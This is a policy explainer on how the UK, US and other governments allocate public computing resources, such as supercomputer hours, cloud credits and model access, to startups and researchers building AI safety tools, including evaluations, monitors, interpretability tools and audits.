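# Public Compute for AI Safety Tools: How Governments Can Allocate Computing Resources to Startups and Researchers

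## What public compute is and who builds safety tools

Public compute is computing capacity that a government owns or pays for and lets others use free or below the market price. AI developers mostly want time on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first designed for drawing images that also suit the arithmetic of AI. Governments in the UK, the US, Canada, India and elsewhere offer such time to researchers and companies. Some potential users build safety tools, meaning software or methods for testing, monitoring, explaining, securing or auditing AI systems. A government that wants more of these tools can give their developers compute, but it must decide who gets it, how much and on what terms. Most of the evidence on those decisions comes from two programmes: the UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR), a group of public supercomputers, and the US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which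 pools computers, models and data from agencies and companies.

### Units and forms of compute

Compute is usually measured in GPU hours. One GPU hour is one GPU in use for one hour. The University of Cambridge's *Zenith quickstart*, a guide for users of the university's newest supercomputer, explains how these hours are counted. A user who takes every GPU on four nodes (servers with eight GPUs each) for an hour uses 32 GPU hours. GPUs that sit idle in an open session still count toward the total.

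An allocation is an award of compute to a named project for a fixed period, usually without cash. At Cambridge, all members of a project share one balance. A team that needs more compute hours or a later end date has to ask well before the project ends, and the university deletes the project's shared files a month after it ends. Isambard-AI, the UK's largest public machine, has 5,448 GPUs, which would provide about 48 million GPU hours if they ran nonstop for a year.

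The amount of computation in a GPU hour depends on the chip, and AIRR alone has used chips from three manufacturers. Analysts therefore sometimes convert GPU hours into hours on a single chip model. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports that the consultancy Technopolis used Nvidia's H100 as the standard in a study of UK demand.

AI developers use these chips for training and inference, which have different requirements. Training means adjusting the numbers inside a model, often billions of them, until its outputs fit a body of data. A large training run needs many chips for days or months, and they must be in one place with fast links because they constantly exchange results. Fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on a finished model, needs far less computing power. Inference means running a finished model to get an answer. Separate requests can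 go to separate machines, so the chips often don't need to be in one place. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which was responsible for AIRR until July 2026, planned for both uses. Its *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) keeps purpose-built supercomputers as the core of the service, mainly for training, and adds flexible commercial cloud capacity, mainly for inference.

When a government owns a machine, it pays for most of the hardware at the start, and a university or laboratory usually runs it. The supply of GPU hours is roughly fixed regardless of demand, and the hardware becomes outdated quickly. Salmon notes that in the year to November 2026, Isambard-AI slipped from 11th to 15th in the TOP500 ranking of the world's supercomputers, and Dawn, an older machine at Cambridge, fell from 92nd to 117th. Rented cloud capacity avoids the ageing problem and is quicker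 to expand, but the government has to keep paying for as long as anyone uses it.

Credits are in effect vouchers that recipients spend on cloud capacity from a provider. Under the UK government's *Cloud access call* (2026), small and medium-sized companies could apply in July for up to £400,000 of credits per project, with room for about 20 projects. The provider's prices determine how many GPU hours the credits buy, so any comparison with an award of hours on a public machine depends on those prices.

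Some credits buy access to a model instead of chips. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which leads NAIRR, lists an offer from OpenAI of up to $1 million in credits for access to its models, for research on AI safety, evaluations and societal impacts. Researchers with these credits can question the models and study their answers, but OpenAI does not hand over the models themselves. This kind of arrangement is called structured access.

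### Four kinds of safety tool

An evaluation suite is a set of tests with a method for scoring them. AILuminate, from the non-profit industry consortium MLCommons, gives a chatbot thousands of prompts across twelve hazard categories, including violent crime and self-harm. Other models then classify each reply as acceptable or unacceptable, and the grade depends on how the share of unacceptable replies compares with that of a reference system. Producing the replies and classifying them both require inference. Tests of AI agents, which act over many steps instead of giving one answer, cost much more per test.

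A runtime monitor checks a system while people are using it. One example is Llama Guard, a language model Meta first released in 2023 that classifies text as safe or unsafe. A chatbot's operator runs each user message and draft reply through it and can block whatever it flags. Meta needed GPUs to fine-tune the model on labelled examples, and anyone who deploys it needs GPUs to run it for as long as the chatbot stays in service.

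Interpretability tools help researchers understand how a model produces its outputs. TransformerLens, a free software library, lets a researcher load a language model and record its activations, the intermediate numbers that each layer passes to the next. The researcher can then change some of those numbers, run the model again and compare the results. If switching off one component stops the model from completing a certain kind of sentence, that component probably plays some part in the task, though it usually takes several such experiments to establish what part. An ordinary chat interface does not allow this work, so the researcher needs a copy of the model on a machine that gives access to its internals. A large model can require several GPUs just to load.

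Audit and security products look for failures that would matter to a customer, a regulator or an attacker. Garak, for example, scans language models much as security teams scan computer networks. It sends a model a library of known attacks, such as forbidden requests in encoded text, then uses automatic detectors to check the replies and reports which attacks worked. An auditor might use that report as evidence alongside documents and interviews with the company's staff. This work is part of assurance, which means measuring and communicating whether an AI system is trustworthy, often through a third party.

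These tools overlap. A model that grades replies in an evaluation can become a monitor with little change, and a library of attacks is also a test set. The tools differ more clearly in how much computing they need. A scanner may need a few hours of inference, while an interpretability project on a large model can occupy a group of GPUs for weeks.

### Who builds them

Large AI companies and governments build some of these tools themselves. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI models, has run evaluations since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. DSIT's annual report for 2025 to 2026 puts the number of models evaluated at more than 30. Such organisations have their own computing power or secure access to someone else's, so public compute matters more to smaller developers.

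Many of the people who build safety tools work in universities. Leon Derczynski began Garak while he was an academic in Copenhagen, and Nvidia now maintains it. Non-profits that build tools include MLCommons and EleutherAI, which started as an online group of volunteers and maintains a widely used collection of language model tests. Among startups, Goodfire in San Francisco develops interpretability tools, and the Swiss company Lakera built a monitor for prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that an AI system will read. Independent researchers also build tools. Neel Nanda wrote the first version of TransformerLens in 2022, after leaving the AI company Anthropic, because he found the available software frustrating.

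Legal form is a poor guide to what a developer is building. Interpretability software has come from both a lone researcher and a venture-backed company. Garak moved from a university to one of the richest companies in the world and remained the same free tool.

### NAIRR: from a task force to an operations centre

The US programme began with the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, in which Congress told NSF to work with the White House science office to set up a task force on whether a shared national resource for AI research was feasible. The task force started work in June 2021 with twelve experts, four each from government, universities and private organisations.

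In its January 2023 plan, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem*, the NAIRR Task Force argued that access to large-scale computing and data was too often limited to well-resourced organisations. It named AI auditing, testing and evaluation, and AI safety among the areas where wider access could bring progress, and it wanted the users to include startups and small businesses as well as universities and non-profits. It estimated the cost at $2.6 billion over six years. Of this, $2.25 billion would pay for the resources, with a new round of investment every two years to keep the equipment up to date.

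NSF launched a smaller pilot in January 2024, with a first call for projects on safe and trustworthy AI. The pilot relied heavily on contributions from agencies and companies. NSF lists $30 million in support from Nvidia, including $24 million of computing on its cloud platform, and $20 million in cloud credits from Microsoft. The Department of Energy offered time on its Summit supercomputer. Some contributions were safety tools. The defence research agency DARPA promised open-source software for testing how well AI systems withstand deliberate attacks, IBM offered datasets and benchmarks for safety evaluation, and MLCommons opened its testing platform. By September 2026 the pilot had supported more than 800 research projects, according to NSF.

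That month, to make the arrangement last, NSF awarded $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which will run a NAIRR Operations Center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*, lists the new centre's duties as coordinating the organisations that supply resources, building a single national portal, training and supporting users, and moving suitable parts of the pilot into permanent service. The award comes to $7 million a year. The task force had estimated that an operating body would need $55 million to $65 million a year for coordination and management, so the centre has roughly an eighth of the lower figure. The centre only coordinates, while the partners still supply the chips and NSF still leads the programme.

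The task force set a goal of advancing trustworthy AI. NSF now words the corresponding goal as advancing "AI interpretability, security and trust", which explicitly includes two of the kinds of safety work described above.

### AIRR: the machines and the department behind them

The UK started with hardware. The government announced the Dawn supercomputer on 1 November 2023 to coincide with its AI Safety Summit, according to *AIRR Dawn*, a short profile from CAKE, a British knowledge-sharing project on research computing. Isambard-AI followed in July 2025. Salmon puts the investment in this first stage at £250 million. The chip counts below come from the UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* and, for Zenith, from the University of Cambridge's user guide.

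| Machine | Operator | Chips | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dawn | University of Cambridge | 1,024 Intel GPUs | Announced November 2023 |
| Isambard-AI | University of Bristol | 5,448 Nvidia superchips | Launched July 2025 |
| Zenith | University of Cambridge | 576 AMD GPUs, 256 of them in a partition for AIRR | In service since August 2026 |
| New mixed-hardware machine | No host yet in July 2026 | General-purpose AI chips plus chips specialised for inference | First phase due early 2028 |

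Dawn's status in AIRR is a little unclear. The UK government's current summary of the programme, *AI Research Resource*, mentions only Isambard-AI and Zenith, while the University of Cambridge's *Dawn* still lists both Cambridge machines as part of AIRR.

In January 2025 the government pledged to expand AIRR at least twentyfold by 2030. That July, DSIT's Compute Roadmap specified more than £1 billion to raise capacity from 21 to 420 AI exaFLOPS. One exaFLOPS is a billion billion calculations a second. The "AI" in the unit normally means low-precision arithmetic, which is good enough for most AI work, so these figures are not comparable with TOP500 scores. DSIT also promised dedicated capacity to AISI and to Sovereign AI, the government unit that invests in AI startups.

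Most of the expansion has yet to arrive. Zenith's AIRR partition has fewer than a twentieth as many GPUs as Isambard-AI, and its newer chips make up little of the difference. The largest announced addition is the mixed-hardware machine, with a budget of £750 million. DSIT was still asking institutions in July whether they could house it, and expected full service only in the financial year 2029/30 (*Expression of Interest*, 2026). (The roadmap's other £750 million supercomputer, in Edinburgh, is a separate national service outside AIRR.) If the timetable slips by much, the 2030 target will be hard to meet. The emphasis on inference may suit people who build evaluations and monitors, since they use much of their computing for inference.

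The universities operate AIRR's machines, and UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder, publishes the guidance for applicants. DSIT set access policy until the summer of 2026, when the prime minister reorganised Whitehall and abolished the department. The UK government's closure notice, *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, lists three successors, including the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST) and the Cabinet Office. BIST is now responsible for AIRR. It decided the awards in the July cloud call, and the University of Cambridge asks Zenith's users to credit it as the department behind the programme. The Cabinet Office took over AI strategy and AISI, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*.

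DSIT used to be responsible for both the public supercomputers and the government's main body of experts on AI safety testing. The supercomputers and the experts now come under different ministers. If BIST wanted AISI's help in judging which safety tools deserve compute, it would have to arrange that with the Cabinet Office.

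## Finding out what developers lack and choosing what to give them

Free compute helps people who build safety tools only if they are short of compute. The evidence on whether they are is mixed, partly because researchers have asked different people about different things, and none of the large studies looked at safety developers as a group. Some of these developers need chips, while others need access to a leading model, an engineer or money.

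### Evidence of a shortage

The best-known evidence concerns who trains large models. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) examines about 650 notable models, meaning those with many citations, historical importance or record-setting results. Of the quarter that used the most computing relative to others of the same period, academic laboratories produced around 65% in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. By 2022, industry-only teams produced about 81%.

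The same researchers compared the hardware that authors reported in papers at NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine learning conference. Groups with industry authors had hardware five times more powerful than other groups', and about 30% of industry teams had better equipment than the best academic set-ups.

So universities have largely dropped out of training the biggest models. It is harder to tell whether academics wanted to train them and couldn't. The causes Besiroglu and colleagues list include a lack of money, a lack of engineers who can run large clusters, and that many academic questions need little computing. Most safety tools start from a finished model anyway, so the cost of the largest training runs matters less to their developers than one might think from these numbers.

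Among the 94 NeurIPS papers in the study that presented new models, all-academic teams released their code about 81% of the time, compared with an estimated 49% for all-industry teams. A government that wants safety tools other people can reuse therefore has some reason to support academics, although the sample is small.

A team at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) surveyed researchers about what held them back. CSET published the first results in a 2023 report by Musser and others, and *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) gave a peer-reviewed account. The team listed about 31,000 people: US-affiliated authors at leading AI conferences and journals, and industry staff it found through LinkedIn. In the spring and summer of 2022, 410 people completed the survey and another 123 answered part of it.

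Most survey respondents did not see compute as their main constraint. 90% rated talent as very or extremely important to the success of their most significant recent project, while 52% said the same of large amounts of compute. If their budget doubled, 52% would first hire people and about a fifth would first buy compute. They had rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or researchers than for lack of compute. Academics and industry researchers reported similar numbers of GPU hours, and most academics did not cite compute as a major reason they might leave for industry.

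Still, about 76% of respondents had at least sometimes revised a project because they had too little compute, and academics were more likely than industry researchers to report that their needs had grown faster than their access. Heavy users worried most, especially those in universities. The survey provides little evidence about startups, since only 17 respondents worked in companies with fewer than 50 employees.

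The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Academics could match industry in GPU hours while using weaker hardware, a possibility Gelles and colleagues acknowledge. Both results also fit a field where most researchers had enough compute but the minority working on large models had far too little.

Both studies are now out of date, since almost all their data come from before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Large language models were then one specialism among several, but most safety tools now test or monitor them. Heavy compute users like those who were worried in 2022 probably make up a larger share of the field today, though nobody has repeated the survey to check.

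More recent figures come from the government-commissioned Technopolis study of UK demand. According to Salmon, Technopolis put current demand at 33 to 40 billion H100 hours a year and expected it to reach 1.1 trillion by 2031. It also estimated that national programmes meet around 15% of current demand for advanced compute.

These numbers are hard to reconcile with the available hardware. Supplying 33 billion hours in a year would take about 3.8 million H100s running nonstop. The national programmes' 15 per cent share would be about 5 billion hours, roughly a hundred times what Isambard-AI could provide. Heavy use of data centres abroad might explain the total, but not the national programmes' share. At least one of the figures must mean something other than it appears to, and officials shouldn't use them to decide the size of a scheme until they know which.

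The survey's sample has problems too. University of Birmingham's *Your chance to shape funding into national AI and HPC infrastructure* reproduces the invitation, which addresses its readers as "active users of HPC for AI" (high-performance computing, the kind that supercomputers provide). A researcher who had given up for lack of compute, or a startup that had only paid for access to someone else's model, might reasonably have ignored it. The sample was not purely academic, though, because techUK's *Call for input* took the same survey to companies through a trade association. The questionnaire, Technopolis and London Economics' *UK High-Performance Computing for AI*, asked for one response per organisation or research group, which makes it harder to see differences within a university. Salmon notes that Technopolis expected users of national facilities to be over-represented.

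Applications give another measure of demand. In June 2026 the Sovereign AI Fund's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reported more than 200 applications in three months, for over 67 million GPU hours. Isambard-AI would have to run nonstop for about 17 months to supply that. Some applicants were building cybersecurity tools, but the fund gave no separate figure for safety. Because the compute is free, applicants also have a strong incentive to ask for a lot. London Economics, which evaluated AIRR's first phase, found that capacity had met users' needs during the period it studied. Salmon reports that London Economics also warned that demand was already starting to strain capacity as Sovereign AI's awards began.

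Some of the people who say they need compute don't use the public machines. SHAREing's *Discussion with AI community on barrier to adopting large shared resources* reports, on anecdotal evidence, that the AI community makes surprisingly little use of large shared machines. One suggested reason is that chip vendors' training material is written for users who have the whole machine to themselves and full administrative control over it. Industry users have told UKRI that they need less computing on average than academics and that their main concern is cost, which their reliance on commercial cloud services makes worse.

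A more useful survey would ask safety developers which projects they dropped or shrank in the past year, what those projects would have cost, and which missing resource stopped them. It would also have to reach people who don't use public computing facilities. Recent computing bills would be better evidence than estimates of future computing hours.

### What different safety tools require

Consider a team that wants to train a small monitor by fine-tuning a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). Suppose it has 200,000 labelled examples of 500 tokens each, a token being a word or part of one. A common rule of thumb puts training at six arithmetic operations per parameter per token:

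6 × 8 billion × 100 million = 4.8 × 10¹⁸ operations

An H100 GPU that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish one run in about 3.3 hours, so a hundred runs with different settings would take about 330 GPU hours. The UK government offers first-time users up to 10,000 GPU hours through AIRR's Gateway route, about thirty times as much. This team is more likely to run short of labelled examples than of computing time.

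The team will need more compute once customers start using the monitor. AIRR's Rapid Access route, which offers small and medium-sized organisations up to 20,000 GPU hours over three months, supports development before a product reaches the market. The developer has to find the money to run the product afterwards.

A team running a large evaluation of AI agents might test them on 300 tasks, ten times each, because agents don't always do the same thing twice. At an assumed $5 per attempt, that costs $15,000 for one model, and the team pays again for each new model it tests. If the models are available only through their developers' services, the team needs permission and credits from those companies. Public chips can help with grading the results but can't run the models.

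Interpretability researchers need a copy of the model they are studying and enough memory to hold it. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024 for anyone to download, has 405 billion parameters. In the usual 16-bit format, they take up 810 gigabytes, so they need at least eleven chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A Gateway award of 10,000 hours would run eleven chips for about 38 days. Much of that time could be wasted, since the chips stay reserved while the researcher reads the results and decides what to try next.

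Many researchers have responded by studying smaller models. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, recorded the largest open-weight model (one that anyone can download) in each of 184 interpretability papers. Of the papers since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%. Much stronger open-weight models were available by then. They suggest that engineering difficulties are part of the reason, as a large model has to be split across machines before anyone can experiment on it.

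Auditors may need very little compute, but they need access to the client's system, documents and staff, which an award of GPU hours doesn't provide.

### Structured access to leading models

The idea that a compute programme should also offer models goes back to the planning of NAIRR. In April 2022, while the task force was still at work, Anderljung, Heim and Shevlane argued for this in *Compute Funds and Pre-trained Models*, published on the website of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. They predicted that companies would increasingly refuse to let others download their best models, to protect revenue and prevent misuse. Researchers would then have to use an application programming interface (API), which lets a program send requests to a model on someone else's computers.

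Anderljung and colleagues proposed that NAIRR build a platform with its own API. The platform would host some models and pass requests on to others that companies preferred to keep on their own machines. Researchers could spend their NAIRR compute budgets on either. The platform would support fine-tuning, interpretability work and side-by-side comparison as well as ordinary questions. Researchers would get access to most models easily but would have to apply for those with a high potential for misuse. NAIRR could restrict how researchers used certain models and watch for suspicious activity, such as the production of large amounts of political content.

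Part of the argument was cost. Anderljung and colleagues estimated that a paper on anti-Muslim bias in GPT-3, OpenAI's leading language model at the time, used less than $100 of computing. Training Gopher, a large DeepMind model from 2021, cost more than $9 million. They calculated that roughly the same amount of money could give every AI doctoral student in the US five times the computing used for the bias paper.

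Anderljung and colleagues expected that persuading companies to take part would be hardest. NAIRR could pay companies or offer strong security for their intellectual property. It could also expect anyone who trained a model on NAIRR compute to share that model through the platform. Because academics have less to lose by sharing, they suggested starting with academics' models and approaching companies once the system worked.

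The prediction about companies was largely right, and NAIRR has adopted a small part of the plan. OpenAI offers model credits through the programme, which let researchers test closed models but not inspect their internals. OpenAI also sets the terms, which is awkward when the research is about its own products. A company that hosts its own model can see what testers send, and it can change or withdraw the model during a study.

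Besiroglu and colleagues thought NAIRR was well placed to set a standard protocol for structured access, but they left open how to limit use of a model without getting in the way of thorough research. A government that buys access for many researchers at once could at least bargain for terms such as a fixed version of the model for the length of a project, written permission to attack it, and a promise not to train on the test questions. A researcher acting alone has little chance of getting any of these.

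### Sharing one copy of a model

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) offers access to the internals of open-weight models. A team at Northeastern University leads it, with a $9 million grant from NSF. NDIF keeps large models loaded and lets many people experiment on the same copy, instead of giving each researcher some machines.

A researcher writes an experiment on an ordinary computer using NNsight, NDIF's free software. NNsight turns the code into a list of instructions about which internal values to read or change, and at what point in the model's calculation. The researcher's computer sends these instructions to NDIF, which carries them out while the model runs and returns only the results the researcher asked to keep. In one example, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues gave a small Llama model the words "The truth is the" and set three of its internal values to a high number. The model's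 next word changed from "truth" to "lie". The intervention took three lines of code, and a researcher could run it on NDIF without downloading the model.

On a typical supercomputer, each research group reserves its own chips and loads its own copy of the model, and it uses up GPU hours even while its researchers are thinking. Sharing one copy between groups reduces this waste. Keeping a copy of Llama 3.1 405B loaded on eleven chips all year would take about 96,000 GPU hours, or 0.2% of Isambard-AI's annual capacity. Dozens of teams could use it, though a busy service would need more copies. For interpretability research on large open-weight models, a shared service looks like a much better use of compute than separate awards.

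NDIF users can study only the models it hosts. It can't host closed models unless their owners agree, and a team that wants to train a large model from scratch still needs a conventional award. Public supercomputing centres could set up similar services for the models that safety researchers request most often.

### Hours, credits and part-payment

| Form of support | Work it suits | Main drawback |
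|---|---|---|
| Hours on a public machine | Training, and experiments on open-weight models | Users may have to adapt their software to unfamiliar hardware |
| Cloud credits | Projects that already run on commercial services | The provider's prices determine how far they go |
| Model credits | Evaluations of closed models | The model's owner sets the terms |
| Shared model facility | Interpretability on large open-weight models | The facility hosts only some models |
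| Part-payment of bills | Companies with revenue or investors | Developers without cash can't pay their share |

Public machines make most sense for long, steady jobs. The government has already paid for the hardware, so an extra project costs little while there is spare capacity. AIRR's awards have ranged from small Gateway and Rapid Access awards to Innovator awards of 50,000 to 150,000 GPU hours over six months. The Innovator route closed to applications in January 2026. Queuing for a supercomputer is inconvenient for someone who needs a few hours of inference at unpredictable times.

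Cloud credits are more convenient for many companies. Under the UK's July 2026 cloud access call, the Hartree Centre, a public computing laboratory, distributes credits and provides software engineers to projects that need them. The engineers could matter as much as the credits, since some researchers who answered the CSET survey warned that people moving to government machines would need technical staff to manage the change.

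Companies had just a week to apply to the cloud call, which excluded universities and independent researchers. BIST planned to score applications on national benefit, impact, the difference that support would make and the team's ability to deliver. If demand far exceeded the 20 or so places, it would filter applications on national benefit and ability to deliver, then hold a ballot. Applicants also had to state a preferred cloud provider, although the UK government would share further details of the available providers and services only with those it selected. Large cloud providers sell access to AI models as well as chips, but an evaluation company could not be sure before applying that it could spend its credits on models.

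Credits can also fail to cover some necessary expenses. Google's TPU Research Cloud gives researchers free time on Google's AI chips, but they pay for storage and ordinary servers themselves. These costs are small compared with the value of the chip time, yet they can stop a researcher with no budget from using the award at all.

Canada and India subsidise compute from commercial providers. Under its 2025 terms, Canada's AI Compute Access Fund pays small and medium-sized companies up to two-thirds of their costs for Canadian cloud compute and up to half for foreign services, and each contribution is between C$100,000 and C$5 million. India negotiates prices with private providers and sells their compute through a government portal. Its 2025 terms covered up to 40% of the cost for eligible users, including startups, students and researchers, and the government put the average subsidised price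 at about ₹65 (under $1) per GPU hour.

Part-payment discourages waste, because a company that pays a third of the bill has a reason not to ask for more than it needs. The company can often keep its existing provider too. But a non-profit with no income may be unable to pay even a third. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, lists the risk of simply subsidising incumbent companies among the drawbacks in its comparison of approaches to public compute. A provider can also raise its prices when it knows the government will cover part of them. India's negotiated prices offer some protection against this.

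Governments can also give cash instead of compute. When Gelles and colleagues asked what the government could usefully provide, 325 respondents chose grants and 268 chose compute. A grant can pay for an engineer or a dataset, and the recipient usually knows better than an official what they lack. The case for compute is strongest when the government already owns the machine or can get a discount that small buyers can't. A programme can also offer both. The Alignment Project, a research fund led by AISI, offers cloud credits alongside grants.

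### A budget for one researcher

Estimates of what a safety developer needs have to include the cost of using AI agents, which barely existed in 2022. Researchers at leading companies now give agents much of their work, including writing code and running experiments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) puts the AI use of the company's median researcher at $2,400 a day at list prices, or $528,000 over 220 working days.

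The largest award in the UK's cloud call is £400,000 ($528,000 at an exchange rate of $1.32 to the pound). It is meant for a whole project, but one OpenAI researcher at that rate would use it up in a year. OpenAI's own offer through NAIRR, up to $1 million in credits, would last two such researchers less than a year. The gap is wider for awards made in compute hours. An award of 20,000 hours on AIRR's Rapid Access route would be worth $528,000 only if each hour were worth about $26, but commercial providers usually rent comparable chips for a few dollars an hour. Even the largest Innovator award would have to be worth $3.52 an hour to reach $528,000.

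Outside researchers may need less than this. OpenAI runs its own models, so its real cost is below the list price, and its staff have little reason to economise. If a safety startup's researchers used a tenth as much, five of them would need $264,000 a year, which a cloud award could cover if BIST allowed them to spend it on models. Hours on a public machine don't give a team access to closed models, but the team could use them to run an open-weight model as its coding agent. The whole team could share four chips. Running them nonstop for 90 days would use 8,640 GPU hours, most of a Gateway award.

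Any figure for researchers' AI use dates quickly. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's median researcher was using just over $600 of AI a day in mid-August, about a quarter of the figure OpenAI published three months later. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* finds a similar pace of growth. Growth this fast can't continue for long, but a government that fixed its awards in August would have been well behind by November.

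Agents can now do some of an engineer's work, which also changes how to read the CSET survey. In 2022 researchers said they lacked skilled people more than computing power, so an official could fairly have concluded that compute was the wrong thing to give them. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, without human help. A team that can't afford another programmer might therefore gain more from model credits than from a larger allocation of chips.

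The government could set awards in money and let recipients divide them between chips and models, much as Anderljung and colleagues proposed for NAIRR in 2022. It could also let recipients change the split during the project. A team building a monitor might spend most of its award on agents while it writes the software, then switch to chips for the final training runs.

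## Should public compute be tied to safety work?

A government ties compute to safety work when it reserves some for safety projects or favors them over other applicants. Otherwise, a team that builds tools for monitoring AI competes for chips with climate scientists and drug companies. Supporters argue that companies produce too little safety knowledge, that untied compute may speed up capability research (work meant to make AI systems more powerful), and that independent scrutiny needs resources AI companies don't control. The first and third arguments are fairly good. The second is weaker, mainly because public machines are so small. Together, the arguments justify tying part of a public machine to safety work, but not all of it.

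### What companies leave undone

In economics, a public good is something whose producer can't stop others from benefiting and that one person can use without leaving less for everyone else. *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025) bases a general case for public compute on this idea. Universities and non-profits create public goods but earn little from them, so they can't afford large numbers of chips. Published safety knowledge fits the definition well. If a university team reports that a popular monitor misses attacks written in a rare language, every company that uses the monitor can fix the problem, including those that paid nothing for the research.

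Companies keep some of the benefit of safety research, and they do a good deal of it. In *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, Kraprayoon (2025) expects companies to fix failures that lose them customers or expose them to lawsuits, such as a chatbot that gives bad customer service or a self-driving car that crashes, but to leave other problems unsolved. Research into why models develop unexpected abilities is expensive and earns little in the short run. Protecting AI infrastructure against hostile states takes years, and companies may fail to coordinate on it. When many AI agents interact and cause harm, it may be unclear who is liable, so nobody has much reason to prevent it.

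In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models the incentive problem using labs that compete for a commercial prize but share the risk of a catastrophe. If there are three equal labs, each counts only a third of the extra risk when it decides how fast to go. Gan holds safety effort fixed, but the same reasoning applies to safety research. A lab that pays for research that lowers the risk for all three gets about a third of the benefit to the industry. It gets a much smaller share of the benefit to society, since a catastrophe would mostly harm people who have no stake in an AI lab.

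The size of the shortfall is hard to estimate. In *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment*, Fox (2025) estimated that the world spends less than $400 million a year on alignment research (broadly, research on keeping powerful AI under human control). Fox took another researcher's estimate of $176 million for companies, universities and charities, added $100 million for government safety institutes, and left a generous margin for error. The total was 0.3% of the venture capital that AI startups raised in 2024. This was a rough estimate from March 2025 and is probably too low now. A small budget makes it more likely that good projects lack funding, but it doesn't prove that the field needs more money.

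Besiroglu and colleagues, who documented the gap in computing power between universities and industry, recommended that public compute schemes favour research that industry is likely to neglect. They listed work on understanding and scrutinising large models and making them safer and more secure, open models for problems with little commercial return, such as neglected tropical diseases and under-resourced languages, and risky research that combines AI with other academic fields. Following this advice would help safety developers, but it would give officials no reason to favour them over someone working on a tropical disease.

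### Does untied compute make AI more dangerous?

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) offer a reason to prioritise safety work when allocating public compute. They use "allocation" to mean changing who gets compute in order to influence which AI systems people build, and when. Governments can use allocation for differential technological development, speeding up technologies that reduce risk relative to those that create it. Sastry, Heim and colleagues welcome general support for non-profits and academics, but think targeted support may work better when a government wants a particular technology. For example, it could subsidise the inference that cyberdefence systems need, or require developers who build defensive tools on subsidised compute to release them as open source.

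The argument for favouring safety work depends on timing. As algorithms and chips improve, any given AI capability becomes cheaper to build. Some dangerous capabilities may eventually need so little hardware that governments can't realistically control who has them. Before that happens, society can use large machines, which are easier to control, to prepare defences. A defence is worth much more if it is ready before the threat, so officials have a reason to favour safety now over other neglected research.

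Sastry and colleagues present these mechanisms as illustrations and say they disagree among themselves about which are desirable. They also warn that subsidised compute needs oversight even when the users are non-profits, because badly supervised science funding has paid for unjustifiably risky research in other fields. Lennart Heim is an author of this paper, Besiroglu and colleagues' study and the 2022 proposal for a NAIRR model platform, so officials shouldn't treat the three as independent endorsements.

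A stronger version of the argument holds that cheap compute makes AI more dangerous unless the government controls its use. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, tested this with a model of developers who buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. In simplified notation:

performance = B × (performance compute)^β

safety = A × (safety compute)^α ÷ performance^θ

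A and B describe how productive the developer is. Safety is the odds that the developer avoids causing a disaster, so a value of 3 means the developer is three times as likely to avoid one as to cause one. The exponents α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with more compute, and θ measures how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more powerful. When the developers are identical, cheaper compute lowers safety if θ is greater than α/β.

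If α and β are both 0.5, as in one of Jensen and colleagues' examples, a developer who doubles both kinds of compute changes safety by a factor of 2^(0.5 − 0.5θ). When θ is 1.5, the factor is 0.84, so the odds of avoiding a disaster fall by 16%. When θ is 0.5, they rise by 19%. Whether the extra compute improves safety therefore depends on θ, which is very hard to measure.

Jensen and colleagues also found that subsidizing a developer who is only slightly more safety-conscious than its rivals often makes the outcome less safe. A small subsidy can intensify the race, whereas a very large one puts the developer so far ahead that it can concentrate on safety. A government should therefore be wary of giving compute to an AI company because its founders seem responsible, and would do better to tie the award to specific safety work. Even then, a company that gets free compute for safety tests it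 would have run anyway can move its own chips to capability research.

Few users of public compute take part in this kind of race. A hospital that trains a model to read scans has little effect on how fast the leading AI companies move. The danger is more plausible for a startup that trains general-purpose models, and an official could impose conditions on that startup without imposing them on the machine's other users.

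### Scrutiny and the cloud companies

Renting chips can create the same conflict of interest as studying OpenAI's products with OpenAI's credits. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that many of the leading AI research groups belong to large cloud providers, such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon, or have partnerships with them. A researcher who tests AI models may therefore be renting chips from the company that built them or sells access to them. Even if the company makes no threats, a researcher whose credits will soon run out may hesitate to publish a result that embarrasses it.

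Some critics think public compute programmes make this dependence worse. In *Democratize AI?* (2021), the AI Now Institute and Data & Society, two American research organisations, objected to the plans for NAIRR and called for more public funding for critical research on AI instead. They expected the government to rent much of the infrastructure from large technology companies, strengthening the companies whose dominance had prompted the plan. In *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021), Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded AI Now, argued that academics who rely on these companies for computing power and data lose some of their freedom to criticise them.

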